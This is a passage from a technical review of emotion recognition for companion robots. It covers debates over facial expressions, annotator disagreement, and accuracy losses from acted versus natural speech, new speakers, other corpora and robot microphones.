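The choice of label would matter little if people's faces reliably showed what they felt. According to the basic-emotion view, which Ekman did most to develop, they often do. On this view, a few emotions evolved together with characteristic expressions, such as a scowl for anger. Its defenders expect expressions to vary around a typical pattern. They also expect people to hide feelings or follow display rules, the social conventions about which feelings to show, so a polite, blank face doesn't contradict the view.

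Much of the evidence for this view comes from people who label faces. Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, co-wrote a HuffPost article reporting nearly 200 replications of the finding that people in very different cultures can match expressions to a list of emotion words. Haidt and Keltner again found clear similarities when they let people in rural India and the United States use their own words. More recently, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found highly similar meanings across cultures for 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression.

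These studies concern perceived emotion, so they can show that viewers agree on what a scowl means, but not that the person scowling is angry. Even this agreement may depend partly on the method. Barrett and colleagues point out that people will also label a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" if researchers give them a story about determination or puzzlement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

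Better support for the basic-emotion view comes from studies that also ask people what they felt. In 1994, Rosenberg and Ekman asked participants to report moment by moment what they had felt during films, and found that the reports and the facial expressions agreed closely in time. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, the intensity of players' reported feelings correlated with the intensity of their expressions at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. These correlations compare each player only with their own reactions to other points, so a player who is always impassive doesn't weaken them. After won points, each one-unit rise in reported intensity also nearly doubled the odds that two independent coders saw a positive expression.

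Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the face predicted for their emotion in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. A Scientific American article gives about 35%, which includes faces that make only some of the movements of a scowl.

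People also scowl when they are not angry, for example when they are concentrating. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often this happens, although a robot would need that rate to judge how likely a scowl is to mean anger. Suppose a user is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those 100. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, that adds 95 scowls. A robot that treated every scowl as anger would be right about only 25 of the 120 scowls, or 21%, even though anger is about four times as likely when she scowls as it is overall.

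### The replies

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is an updated meta-analysis of how often emotions occur with their predicted expressions. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were counted. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six basic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* (Witkower, Rule and Tracy, 2023) presents the opposite conclusion from the same data. Witkower and colleagues point out that the association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology, and argue that it would have been larger still if the main analyses had included studies of amusement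 and studies that followed the same person over time.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in psychology and good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected. But it means that one accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other, which is very little for a robot that has to judge what one person feels at one moment.

Other critics object to the list of six emotions. *Mapping the Passions* (2019), a reply published in the same journal issue as the review by Barrett and colleagues, argues that tests of six emotions and six typical faces don't cover everything a face can reveal. People distinguish dozens of emotions, and expressions can blend.

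For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues built the BRAVE collection by showing people 2,185 short videos of subjects such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and recording 45,231 reactions through the viewers' webcams. Viewers chose all the emotions that applied from a list of 34 and rated the intensity of each. The researchers found 21 distinct dimensions in these reports and could predict at least 12 of them from facial expressions. When they averaged the reactions to each video, the correlation between predicted and reported emotion was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

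The averages show what a video typically makes people feel, which is easier to predict than what one viewer feels. Predictions from a single person's face were only modestly accurate. Cowen and colleagues also told participants to "react in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings", after people in pilot tests said they had suppressed their reactions. The results therefore show what faces can convey when people want to be understood, and may overstate what faces reveal otherwise. Cowen works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition software.

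*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a third position, appraisal theory, in which individual facial movements result from particular appraisals of an event. On this view, observers infer these appraisals first and then the emotion. A lowered brow might indicate that something is in the person's way, whether or not she would call herself angry.

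### What the dispute means for a robot with several channels

If most of the variation comes from people hiding a shared signal, more recordings and better cameras should make a single face classifier work better for everyone, and voice and words could help reveal hidden feelings. If it comes mostly from the person and the situation, as Barrett and colleagues believe, a general classifier will soon stop improving. The robot would need to learn how its own user's face moves and what has just happened to her. Cowen's results suggest that it should use a longer list of emotions and allow several at once.

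All sides have reason to favour using several channels. Barrett and colleagues reject reading feelings from the face alone, but suggest that many weak signs could work together, especially if researchers analyse each person separately. In the scowling example, a scowl is five times as common when the user is angry as when she isn't. Suppose a certain tone of voice is four times as common and certain words six times as common. If the three signs are independent apart from their link to anger, they multiply the odds of anger by 5 × 4 × 6 = 120, from 1 to 19 (a 5% probability) to 120 to 19 (86%). The real gain would be smaller, because a person who is hiding anger tends to control all three.

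That control is often incomplete. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children received a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, but often looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about it. A classifier that used only the smile would have labelled them happy.

### Testing people and software against self-reports

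*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) compared human and automatic readings of faces with what people said they had felt. A hidden camera filmed adults who were alone, watching videos or using a computer, in tasks designed to provoke a positive, negative or neutral state. Afterwards, the adults rated their own feelings on 12 emotions, each from 0 to 5. In total, 1,383 social science students labelled 232 of the recordings, with about 29 students for each one, and a commercial program, Affdex, analysed the same faces. The comparison used only the six basic emotions and took the highest-rated one as the felt emotion.

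Human observers matched the self-report for 43% of the recordings, and Affdex matched it for 30%. Neither identified any of the six people who had mainly felt fear. Affdex labelled a quarter of the happy people as disgusted.

Half of the people in the comparison had mainly felt happy, so a program that always answered "happy" would have scored higher than both. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement expected by chance Pₑ:

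κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. Here it was about 0.30 for the human judges, so kappa was (0.43 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.19.

| Judge | Matches the self-report | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43% | 0.19 |
| Affdex | 30% | 0.07 |
| Always answering "happy" | 50% | 0 |

These results probably understate what a conversational robot could do. The judges had only the face, the felt emotions may have been mild, and people who are alone have no one to communicate with. Tcherkassof and Dupré cite a study of bowlers who rarely smiled while facing the pins after a good throw but often smiled when they turned to their friends. A user will probably smile more at a robot that talks to her than at a screen, but the smile may be a greeting rather than a sign of happiness.

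People don't always show their feelings around others either. In another study they cite, passengers reporting lost luggage at an airport said they felt emotions such as anger or sadness but showed few negative expressions, and the staff's judgments of their feelings had little relation to what the passengers reported. IEMOCAP includes an acted version of this situation, but its actors had to make their feelings clear enough for observers to label, which the real passengers had no reason to do.

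### How far annotators agree

Observers also disagree with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same calculation to more than two annotators, was 0.43 for MELD. If the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the test set, two of them would agree by chance about 29% of the time, and this kappa would mean that they chose the same label for roughly 60% of utterances.

Majority voting hides this disagreement. A turn that two annotators call sad and one calls neutral gets the same label as a turn that all three call sad. If no label gets a majority, researchers usually discard the turn. In IEMOCAP, this removes some 2,550 turns, about a quarter of the corpus, from the usual tests. One of them is the friend's "What?" after the engagement announcement. Published scores therefore leave out many of the most ambiguous turns, which a robot still has to respond to.

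Disagreement also limits the score that a perfect system could reach. Suppose that everyone would give the same label to 50 of 100 test turns. For each of the other 50, 60% of people would choose one label, such as "sad", and 40% another, such as "neutral". Researchers ask three people about each turn and keep the majority label. The chance that at least two of the three choose the more common label is

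0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A perfect system would always give the label most people would choose. It would be right on all 50 clear turns and, on average, on 32.4 of the ambiguous ones, for a score of about 82%. The remaining errors occur because the majority of the three annotators happened to differ from most people. With 25 annotators per turn, the expected score would rise to about 92%.

A real system can exceed such a limit by learning the habits of particular annotators, especially if the same people labelled the training and test data. That would raise its score without making it better at recognising a stranger's emotions. Adding more annotators only improves the measure of what people perceive. If most people think the woman who says "I'm fine" is calm, a panel of 25 will be more certain of the wrong answer than a panel of three.

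### Labels that change with the evidence

Labels also depend on what annotators can see and hear. In about a third of the test clips in CH-SIMS, the Chinese video collection, the label for at least one channel, such as sound or video alone, contradicted the overall label. The EMPATHIC project, which recorded older adults talking to a virtual coach, also labelled sound and video separately.

Knowing the situation can change how people label the same face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors' faces varied for most emotions and were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. People rated the photographs differently depending on whether they also had the scenario.

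If someone says "I'm fine" in a sad voice, annotators who watch the full video may label it sad. A text classifier trained on that label has to find sadness in words that don't express it, and may learn a false rule, such as that "fine" is a sad word. Annotators who have only the transcript would label it neutral or positive, and a system that correctly detected sadness in the voice would be marked wrong. Separate labels for face, voice and words avoid both errors, but annotators have to do several times as much work.

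### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of choosing a winner, researchers can keep the share of votes for each emotion and train the system to predict those shares. A common training penalty is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ y(c) ln p(c)

where y(c) is the share of annotators who chose emotion c and p(c) is the probability that the system gives it. Suppose that 60% of annotators chose "sad" and 40% chose "neutral". One system gives these emotions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

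| Training label | Penalty for 0.6 / 0.4 | Penalty for 0.99 / 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only: "sad" | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Share of votes: 60% sad, 40% neutral | 0.67 | 1.85 |

Training on the vote shares favours a system that reproduces the annotators' doubt, while training on the majority label favours one that is almost certain. A companion robot would have reason to reply cautiously if the system scored two emotions at 0.6 and 0.4, but not if it scored one at 0.99. Training on vote shares needs enough annotators, however. With three, the recorded share can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, so a real split of 60 to 40 will often appear as complete agreement.

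Self-reports can record mixed feelings in the same way. In 35% of the original 358 recordings in Tcherkassof and Dupré's study, the person gave the same highest rating to more than one emotion, so the researchers had to label the recordings "undetermined". Cowen and colleagues avoided the problem by letting viewers report several emotions, each with its own intensity.

Open-vocabulary labels let annotators describe emotions in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. They can describe a speaker as "disappointed but trying not to show it", which they couldn't record if they had to choose between "sad" and "neutral". Zhang and colleagues describe OV-MERD, a test set of 332 clips with several freely worded labels each. They also describe MVEI, in which models judge whether a statement about the emotion in an image is correct, so more than one description can be right. Open labels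 could also help researchers combine corpora, which often follow incompatible theories of emotion. For example, IEMOCAP has a label for frustration that MELD lacks.

Most of these labels still come from observers. An annotator can write "disappointed but trying not to show it" only if the recording contains some sign of the disappointment.

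## How much accuracy is lost when emotions are not acted?

MEDUSA, which won a 2025 competition to recognise eight emotions in podcast speech, was right about 43.2% of the clips (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *MEDUSA*). Another system, EmoFormer, can reach 91.5% on RAVDESS, in which 24 actors perform eight emotions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested EmoFormer on RAVDESS actors whose voices were not in its training data, and its accuracy fell to 55.2%. That drop, on acted speech alone, is three-quarters of the 48-point difference between the two systems' scores, so the difference can't all be attributed to natural speech being harder.

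The remaining 12 points don't measure the effect of acting either, because the systems' designs and the lists of emotions both differ. To find out how much accuracy is lost when emotions are natural rather than acted, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

### New speakers

Many researchers divide acted recordings at random, so clips of the same actor end up in both the training and test sets. Since each actor performs every emotion, a model can learn how each one sounds when angry or sad. This doesn't help it recognise emotion in people it hasn't heard before.

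Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained each of seven published model designs twice, once with the data split randomly and once with the test speakers held out of training. The table shows accuracy for two of the designs, EmoFormer and a small classifier on top of a frozen pre-trained speech model, wav2vec 2.0.

| Design | Acted corpus | Speakers | Random division | New speakers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
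| EmoFormer | EMO-DB | 10 | 93.4% | 64.2% | 14.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | EMO-DB | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% | 14.3% |
| EmoFormer | SAVEE | 4 | 89.1% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | SAVEE | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% | 14.3% |
| EmoFormer | EARS | 107 | 80.4% | 49.6% | 14.3% |

Across all the designs and the three smaller corpora (RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE), accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 points lower in the new-speaker tests than in the random-division tests. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute this to memorised speakers, but a second leak of test data into the training set probably contributed. Developers often enlarge a corpus with copies of each clip, shifted in pitch or stretched in time. If they make the copies before dividing the corpus, an altered copy of a test clip can end up in the training set. The random-division tests reproduced this mistake for EmoFormer and several other designs, and the new-speaker tests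 removed it.

The EARS results suggest that the copies matter a great deal. The 749 clips came from 107 speakers and covered seven emotions, which works out at exactly one clip per speaker for each emotion. If the clips were distributed that way, EmoFormer had no other angry clip of a test speaker from which to learn how that person sounds when angry, yet it still lost 31 points.

The wav2vec 2.0 design used no altered copies, so its accuracy losses are a better estimate of the effect of new speakers. It lost 7 points on EMO-DB, 14 on RAVDESS and 26 on SAVEE. The SAVEE figure may still be too high, because the dataset has only four speakers and holding one out leaves at most three to learn from.

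Pre-training seems to protect against much of the loss. On SAVEE, EmoFormer was ahead of the pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 design with familiar speakers but 29 points behind with new ones. A manufacturer relying on the usual published scores would therefore choose the model that is worse with new users. A claim of over 90% accuracy, such as UBTECH's, means little unless the test speakers were new.

The standard IEMOCAP test avoids this problem by holding out two actors, but MELD's main cast presumably appears in both training and test data.

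### Mostly neutral turns

The mix of emotions can hide a loss of accuracy as well as exaggerate it. A classifier that recognises 80% of neutral turns and 40% of the turns in each of seven other emotions would be 45% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of all eight, but 72% accurate in a conversation that is 80% neutral. Emotions tend to be fairly evenly represented in acted corpora but not in natural conversation, so a system's accuracy can rise outside the laboratory even if it recognises no emotion any better.

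Macro-F1 shows the problem because it counts every class equally. *SpEmoC* (2026), which introduces a corpus with balanced classes, reports weighted F1 and macro-F1 for a fusion model called EMOE. When trained and tested on MELD, the model had a higher weighted F1 than on the new corpus (58.9% against 53.4%) but a much lower macro-F1 (38.6% against 52.7%).

Training on balanced data barely improved recognition of fear, the rarest emotion in MELD. The model trained on SpEmoC had an F1 of 40.4% for fear on its own corpus but only 8.3% on MELD, compared with 7.3% for the model trained on MELD itself. Fear is so rare in MELD that even a small share of neutral turns mislabelled as fear can outnumber the real cases.

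### Posed and spontaneous faces

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) tested one commercial program, FACET, on 3,812 videos. In nine of the databases, people had posed or acted the expressions. In the other five, they reacted to films or tasks meant to provoke an emotion. FACET identified the intended emotion out of six in 70.3% of the posed videos and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so FACET's advantage over guessing was about half as large for the spontaneous videos.

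People also find spontaneous expressions harder to recognize. Krumhuber and colleagues showed 124 observers a sample of 162 videos, with nearly equal numbers for each emotion. The observers and FACET were both right about 65% of the time, and both did better on the posed videos. A better program may therefore not recover all the lost accuracy. Some faces may show too little to identify the emotion, and some labels may be wrong. The correct label for a posed video is the emotion the person was told to show, but a film meant to frighten people may only have surprised them.

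The observers rated the spontaneous expressions weaker than the posed ones, at 3.7 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale. In the full set, the spontaneous faces were also less like the textbook patterns of muscle movement for each emotion. How closely a face matched these patterns accounted for about 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right.

It also helps explain why accuracy differed so much among the posed databases. FACET was right about 97% of the videos in two databases in which people followed instructions to make a particular expression. In GEMEP, where actors played out emotional scenarios, it was right only 34% of the time. It did better on one of the spontaneous databases, UT Dallas, at 58%. FACET was evidently good at recognising textbook expressions, which even a trained actor doesn't necessarily produce when playing a scene.

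Part of the 26-point drop, however, comes from the view of the face rather than the expression. People in the spontaneous videos moved their heads more, and their faces filled less of the picture. Krumhuber and colleagues found that tilting or moving the head lowered accuracy, while longer videos raised it.

An experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of weak expressions. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) reports that FACET's predecessor recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions in that experiment but only 21% of subtle ones. People recognised 88% of the intense expressions and 79% of the subtle ones. In this case, the subtle faces did contain enough evidence, but the software missed it.

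Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 467 posed and 470 spontaneous videos. Overall, the programs were right on 48% to 62% of the videos, compared with 72% for 14 human observers. Most of the programs did worse on the spontaneous videos. But 42% of the spontaneous videos showed happiness, and only three showed anger. A program that labelled every video "happiness" would score 42% on the spontaneous videos and 17% on the posed ones, so the overall scores probably understate how badly the programs handled the other emotions.

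The imbalance matters because happiness may be unusually easy to see in everyday faces. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* reports three studies in which human observers recognised negative emotions better than positive ones in posed expressions, but positive ones better in spontaneous expressions. A carer who relies on a test with posed faces could therefore overestimate how well a robot notices sadness or fear.

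These commercial programs are old, but newer models also have trouble with spontaneous video. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) reports that five models scored between 30% and 42% on clips of children reacting naturally. Always answering "happy" would have scored 34%. Children's faces may add difficulties, but several causes of the low scores apply at any age. The models classified single frames, while each label described a whole clip, and most frames showed a neutral face or a passing movement. Choosing the frame in which the face had changed most did not help, because the largest changes came from talking and turning the head.

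### Moving a voice model to other recordings

In a cross-corpus test, researchers train a system on one collection of recordings and test it on another. This usually lowers the score, which can drop even when both collections are acted. MELD and CAER, for example, both contain professional performances from television shows. In *SpEmoC*, EMOE's macro-F1 on MELD was 38.6% after training on MELD and 21.2% after training on CAER. Always answering "neutral" would give about 9%, so training on CAER instead of MELD removed nearly 60% of the model's advantage over that baseline.

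In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), a voice model trained on IEMOCAP and tested on real calls to an emergency centre had an unweighted average recall of 61.9%. It only had to distinguish anger from neutral speech, so guessing would give 50%. It did substantially better when trained and tested on the same corpus. However, the emergency calls also differed from IEMOCAP in language and purpose, and the researchers could not tell how much of the drop these differences caused.

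*Automatic Analysis of the Emotional Content of Speech in Daylong Child-Centered Recordings* (2021) describes classifiers for speech recorded in a neonatal intensive care unit. They classified valence and arousal separately, each into two levels, so chance was 50% for each. The study allows a closer comparison because the researchers kept the test recordings and the eGeMAPS voice measurements the same and changed the source of the training labels.

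| Training labels | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own recordings | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| Four other corpora combined | 56.8% | 65.5% |
| EMO-DB alone | 53.4% | 62.7% |

The scores are unweighted average recall. Recognition of arousal transferred from the four other corpora almost without loss, while recognition of valence lost about 70% of its advantage over chance. Since eGeMAPS contains very little information about words, the sound of the voice must have carried some evidence of valence in the unit. But sound was apparently related to valence differently there than in the other corpora.

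Domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new setting, recovered the whole loss for arousal but none of it for valence. The researchers adapted a model trained on EMO-DB, a corpus of acted German speech, using recordings from the unit without their labels. The score for arousal rose to 71.0%, and to 73.2% when they also used some labels. The score for valence stayed near chance, at 49.7% without labels and 51.3% with some.

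*A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (Milner, Jalal and colleagues, 2022) used four corpora of acted, deliberately provoked and natural emotions, all in English so that language did not differ between them. Knowledge from one corpus still did not transfer successfully to another without adjustment. Continuing training on the new corpus worked better, but this requires labels. Domain adversarial training also worked better. In this method, the network learns to recognise emotion while a second training goal discourages it from keeping information about which corpus a clip came from.

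A robot in use has no emotion labels for its owner's speech, so it would help if its model could adapt without them as it listened. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that such methods brought minimal improvement when a model moved from the scripted part of IEMOCAP to the improvised part. The researchers suspect that these methods suit changes that affect all recordings in much the same way, and that the change from acted to natural emotion is too inconsistent. They also note that the improvised emotions in IEMOCAP are typically more intense than the scripted ones, so less scripted speech isn't always less emotional. Actors performed both parts, so this experiment tests the effect of a script more than the effect of acting.

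Improvised recordings may nevertheless be better training material. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), models trained only on improvised speech did better in most cases than those trained only on scripted speech. A larger pre-trained model may also help. *ParaLBench* (2024) compares ten speech models on IEMOCAP, MELD and podcast recordings. Models that did well within a corpus tended to do well across corpora, and WavLM was among the best. wav2vec 2.0 did poorly in several of these tests, so accuracy with new actors doesn't guarantee accuracy in a new kind of conversation.

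One advantage of natural speech is that the words depend on the feeling. In many acted corpora, people say the same sentences in every emotion, so a transcript can't help tell the emotions apart. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two speech language models, without training them for the task, on 28 acted corpora and seven natural ones. When asked to transcribe the speech before answering, Qwen2-Audio had a lower macro-F1 on 22 of the acted corpora but a higher one on six of the natural ones. Audio Flamingo 3 did worse with a transcript on all seven natural corpora. Even with the best prompt for each corpus, both models scored below ordinary trained systems on all 30 corpora that allowed the comparison.

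### The 2025 podcast challenge

The most direct way to address the shortage of unacted speech is to build larger collections of it. The biggest test of this approach was a competition at Interspeech, a speech research conference. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules, which kept the test speakers out of the training data. The recordings came from MSP-Podcast, a collection of spontaneous speech by more than 2,000 people. Competitors had 84,260 clips for training systems to classify speech as anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral.

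The test set had 400 clips of each of eight emotions, so chance was 12.5%. The organisers' baseline, a WavLM model trained on the podcasts, had a macro-F1 of 32.9%, according to Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*. MEDUSA won with 43.2%. Dutta and colleagues came fourth out of 166 submissions with 41.8%, then reached 44.0% after the deadline, once they finished training one of their five models. The best score at a similar competition in 2024 was about 35%, according to Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*.

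These scores show how hard the task is, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost, because nobody ran the same test on acted speech. They also don't mean that a robot would misread 57% of its user's turns, because the organisers made every emotion equally common in the test, and the emotions on which systems do worst are rare in real speech. On the development set, where about 29% of the clips with one of the eight labels were neutral, the combined system of Feng and colleagues had an accuracy of 57.0% but a macro-F1 of 43.1%.

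As researchers usually do, the organisers also left out clips on which the annotators disagreed, which made the test easier than real life. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) notes that at least five people labelled each clip, and that they did not agree on one emotion for about 19% of the training clips. Some of these clips probably contain mixed feelings, and others may be unclear.

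Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues used four techniques that each raised macro-F1 by a few points at most on their own test data. They trained on the ambiguous clips by using the share of votes for each emotion as the label. Training on single labels instead lowered the average macro-F1 of four component models from 42.1% to 38.9%. Replacing their fusion method with late fusion lowered it to 39.6%, and leaving out a stage of training on balanced samples lowered it to 41.6%. Combining 14 models raised the score from 44.0% for the best single model to 47.2%, but the combined system scored four points lower on the organisers' hidden test.

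Keeping the minority votes may also help a model transfer to a different corpus. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes models trained on podcasts and tested on another corpus, MSP-IMPROV. Models trained on all the annotators' ratings did better than those trained on the majority vote on most versions of the test set.

Rare emotions remained the hardest to recognize. The training data had about 1,100 fearful clips and 26 times as many neutral ones. On a balanced validation set, the system by Dutta and colleagues had an F1 of 63% for happiness and 56% for sadness, but 26% for fear and 23% for contempt. For fear, its two speech-only models scored 12% and 17%, while a large text model with no training on the podcasts reached 29% from automatic transcripts. It may be easier to learn how people express fear in words from general text than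 to learn how fear sounds from so few clips.

Large models can still misread emotion despite what they have learned from text. Dutta gives an example of an utterance that all six annotators heard as fearful, but Google's Gemini 3 labelled it happy and gave an incorrect explanation. Dutta chose this single case to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### Which comparisons are controlled?

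None of these experiments recorded the same people both acting an emotion and feeling it, with the same equipment and topics. The closest estimate for faces is FACET's 26-point drop. For voices, the best-controlled results concern new speakers and new training data, and neither isolates the effect of acting.

| Comparison | Scores | Chance or constant answer | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to new actors, wav2vec 2.0 on EMO-DB | 96.8% to 89.9% accuracy | 14.3% | Yes, for speakers; all speech is acted |
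| Familiar to new actors, EmoFormer on EARS | 80.4% to 49.6% accuracy | 14.3% | Partly; altered copies of test clips were also removed |
| Posed to spontaneous faces, FACET | 70.3% to 44.5% accuracy | 17% | Partly; same software, but different people, labels and head movement |
| MELD to CAER as training data, tested on MELD | 38.6% to 21.2% macro-F1 | 9% | Partly; same model and test set, but both corpora are performed |
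| Hospital unit's own labels to four other corpora, valence | 72.9% to 56.8% average recall | 50% | Partly; same test recordings and voice measurements, but several differences in training data |
| The same comparison for arousal | 67.6% to 65.5% average recall | 50% | Partly, for the same reason |
| IEMOCAP to emergency calls | 61.9% average recall on the calls | 50% | No; language and task also changed |
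| Podcast challenge, baseline to winner | 32.9% to 43.2% macro-F1 | 12.5% | Yes, for comparing systems; there is no acted speech to compare with |
| EmoFormer on RAVDESS to MEDUSA on podcasts | 91.5% to 43.2% accuracy | 12.5% | No; system, speakers, emotions and recordings all changed |

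## How much is lost to the robot's sensors and surroundings?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a robot's microphones more easily than the effect of acting, because they can play existing recordings to a robot and compare scores on the originals with scores on what the robot records. In *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction*, Lakomkin, Zamani and colleagues (2018) played utterances from IEMOCAP, the corpus of acted conversations, through loudspeakers 1.6 metres from the head of an iCub, a humanoid robot. They recorded the sound through the microphones in the robot's ears, in a room with running projectors and computers. A network trained on the original recordings had an unweighted average recall of 55.9% on the originals and 30.3% on the robot's versions. Guessing among the four emotions would have given 25%.

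### Distance, echoes and motor noise

As a user moves away from the robot, their voice reaches it more faintly while the background noise stays the same. In open space, each doubling of the distance lowers the speech level by about 6 decibels, so moving from half a metre to two metres away makes the voice 12 decibels quieter. Indoors, walls and furniture also reflect the voice, and the delayed copies blur one sound into the next. *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (2025) reports that this reverberation impairs speech recognition software but gives human listeners little trouble. The robot's own fans and joint motors add more noise, often very close to the microphones.

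Lakomkin and colleagues then trained the same network on altered copies of the clean recordings. They changed the tempo and loudness, simulated room echoes, and mixed in household sounds such as knocking, alarms and kitchen noise. None of the copies contained the iCub's own noise.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | Macro-F1 | Arousal (correlation) | Valence (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
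| Clean | Clean | 53.1% | 0.715 | 0.525 |
| Clean | Robot's | 14.4% | 0.572 | 0.076 |
| Altered copies | Clean | 54.0% | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Altered copies | Robot's | 41.1% | 0.658 | 0.330 |

Without the altered copies, the robot could still estimate arousal fairly well but had almost no information about valence. With them, the network recovered about two-thirds of the lost macro-F1. Most of this improvement came from the added background noise. Leaving out the noise lowered the score on the robot's recordings by 37%, while leaving out the simulated echoes raised it slightly. A second network with a different design gained much less from the same treatment, and its score rose only from 24.7% to 31.2%.

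These are small networks from 2018, but newer ones also lose accuracy. In *Speech emotion recognition in real static and dynamic human-robot interaction scenarios*, Grágeda, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested podcast speech under real robot conditions, both static and moving. Even after training that simulated the acoustics of the test room, the average concordance correlation coefficient was lower than on the original recordings, by 22% for a wav2vec 2.0 model and 29% for an older type of network. Movement made little difference.

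They also tried beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction. The simplest version, delay-and-sum, shifts the signals so that the user's voice lines up across the microphones, then adds them. This strengthens the voice and partly cancels noise from elsewhere. Delay-and-sum more than doubled the older network's score when that network had been trained only on the original podcasts. Such gains are hard to compare across teams because, as *ROBUSER* points out, the field has lacked a standard way of testing emotion models in noise.

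### From a distant voice to a wrong transcript

People raise their voices when they are far away, but a loudspeaker plays an utterance the same way at any distance. Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded 98 actors in their own homes for *BERSting at the Screams*. The actors spoke and shouted nonsense phrases, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", in seven emotions, with a phone placed in 19 positions, from beside the face to the far side of a wall or door.

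Whisper turbo, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, got 22% of the words wrong when the phone was near the body, 27% at one to two metres, 32% across the room and 45% from outside the room. These rates are probably higher than a robot's would be in ordinary conversation. The clips contained nonsense phrases, which give the software no context, and many were shouted. The phone was sometimes in a bag or face down, whereas a robot can use several microphones.

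The emotion in the voice affected transcription accuracy almost as much as the distance did. Whisper turbo got 22% of words wrong in neutral speech, 34% in fearful speech and 39% in sad speech, where many of the actors sobbed. The actors used the same set of phrases for every emotion, so the wording can't explain the difference. A robot's transcript may therefore be least reliable when its user is upset.

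Distance had less effect on three emotion classifiers that Tuttösí and colleagues tested on the voices, mainly because the classifiers did poorly everywhere. One labelled most clips as angry, possibly because of the shouting. The scores count the emotion each actor was told to express as the correct answer, but no listeners had checked whether the clips conveyed it.

Li's thesis shows how much speech recognition errors affect emotion recognition. Li transcribed IEMOCAP with 11 speech recognition models of varying quality and trained an emotion classifier on each set of transcripts. The table gives accuracy for four emotions, and the last column gives the results when the voice is added by early fusion.

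| Transcript | Words wrong | Accuracy, words alone | Accuracy, words and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| Whisper large | 12% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| Whisper tiny | 27% | 59.5% | 71.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 28% | 57.1% | 69.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, least training | 40% | 52.8% | 69.1% |

A transcription error rate of 12% did not measurably harm the classifier's results. At 40%, its score fell by about ten points when it used only the words, but by less than four when it also used the voice. Whisper tiny and the larger wav2vec 2.0 model made nearly the same number of errors, but results from their transcripts differed by 2.5 points, presumably because some words matter more than others. For example, dropping "not" from "the pain is not bad" reverses its meaning, while dropping "the" is harmless. On podcasts, transcription errors lowered the scores for valence and left those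 for arousal almost unchanged, as one would expect if the words mostly convey valence.

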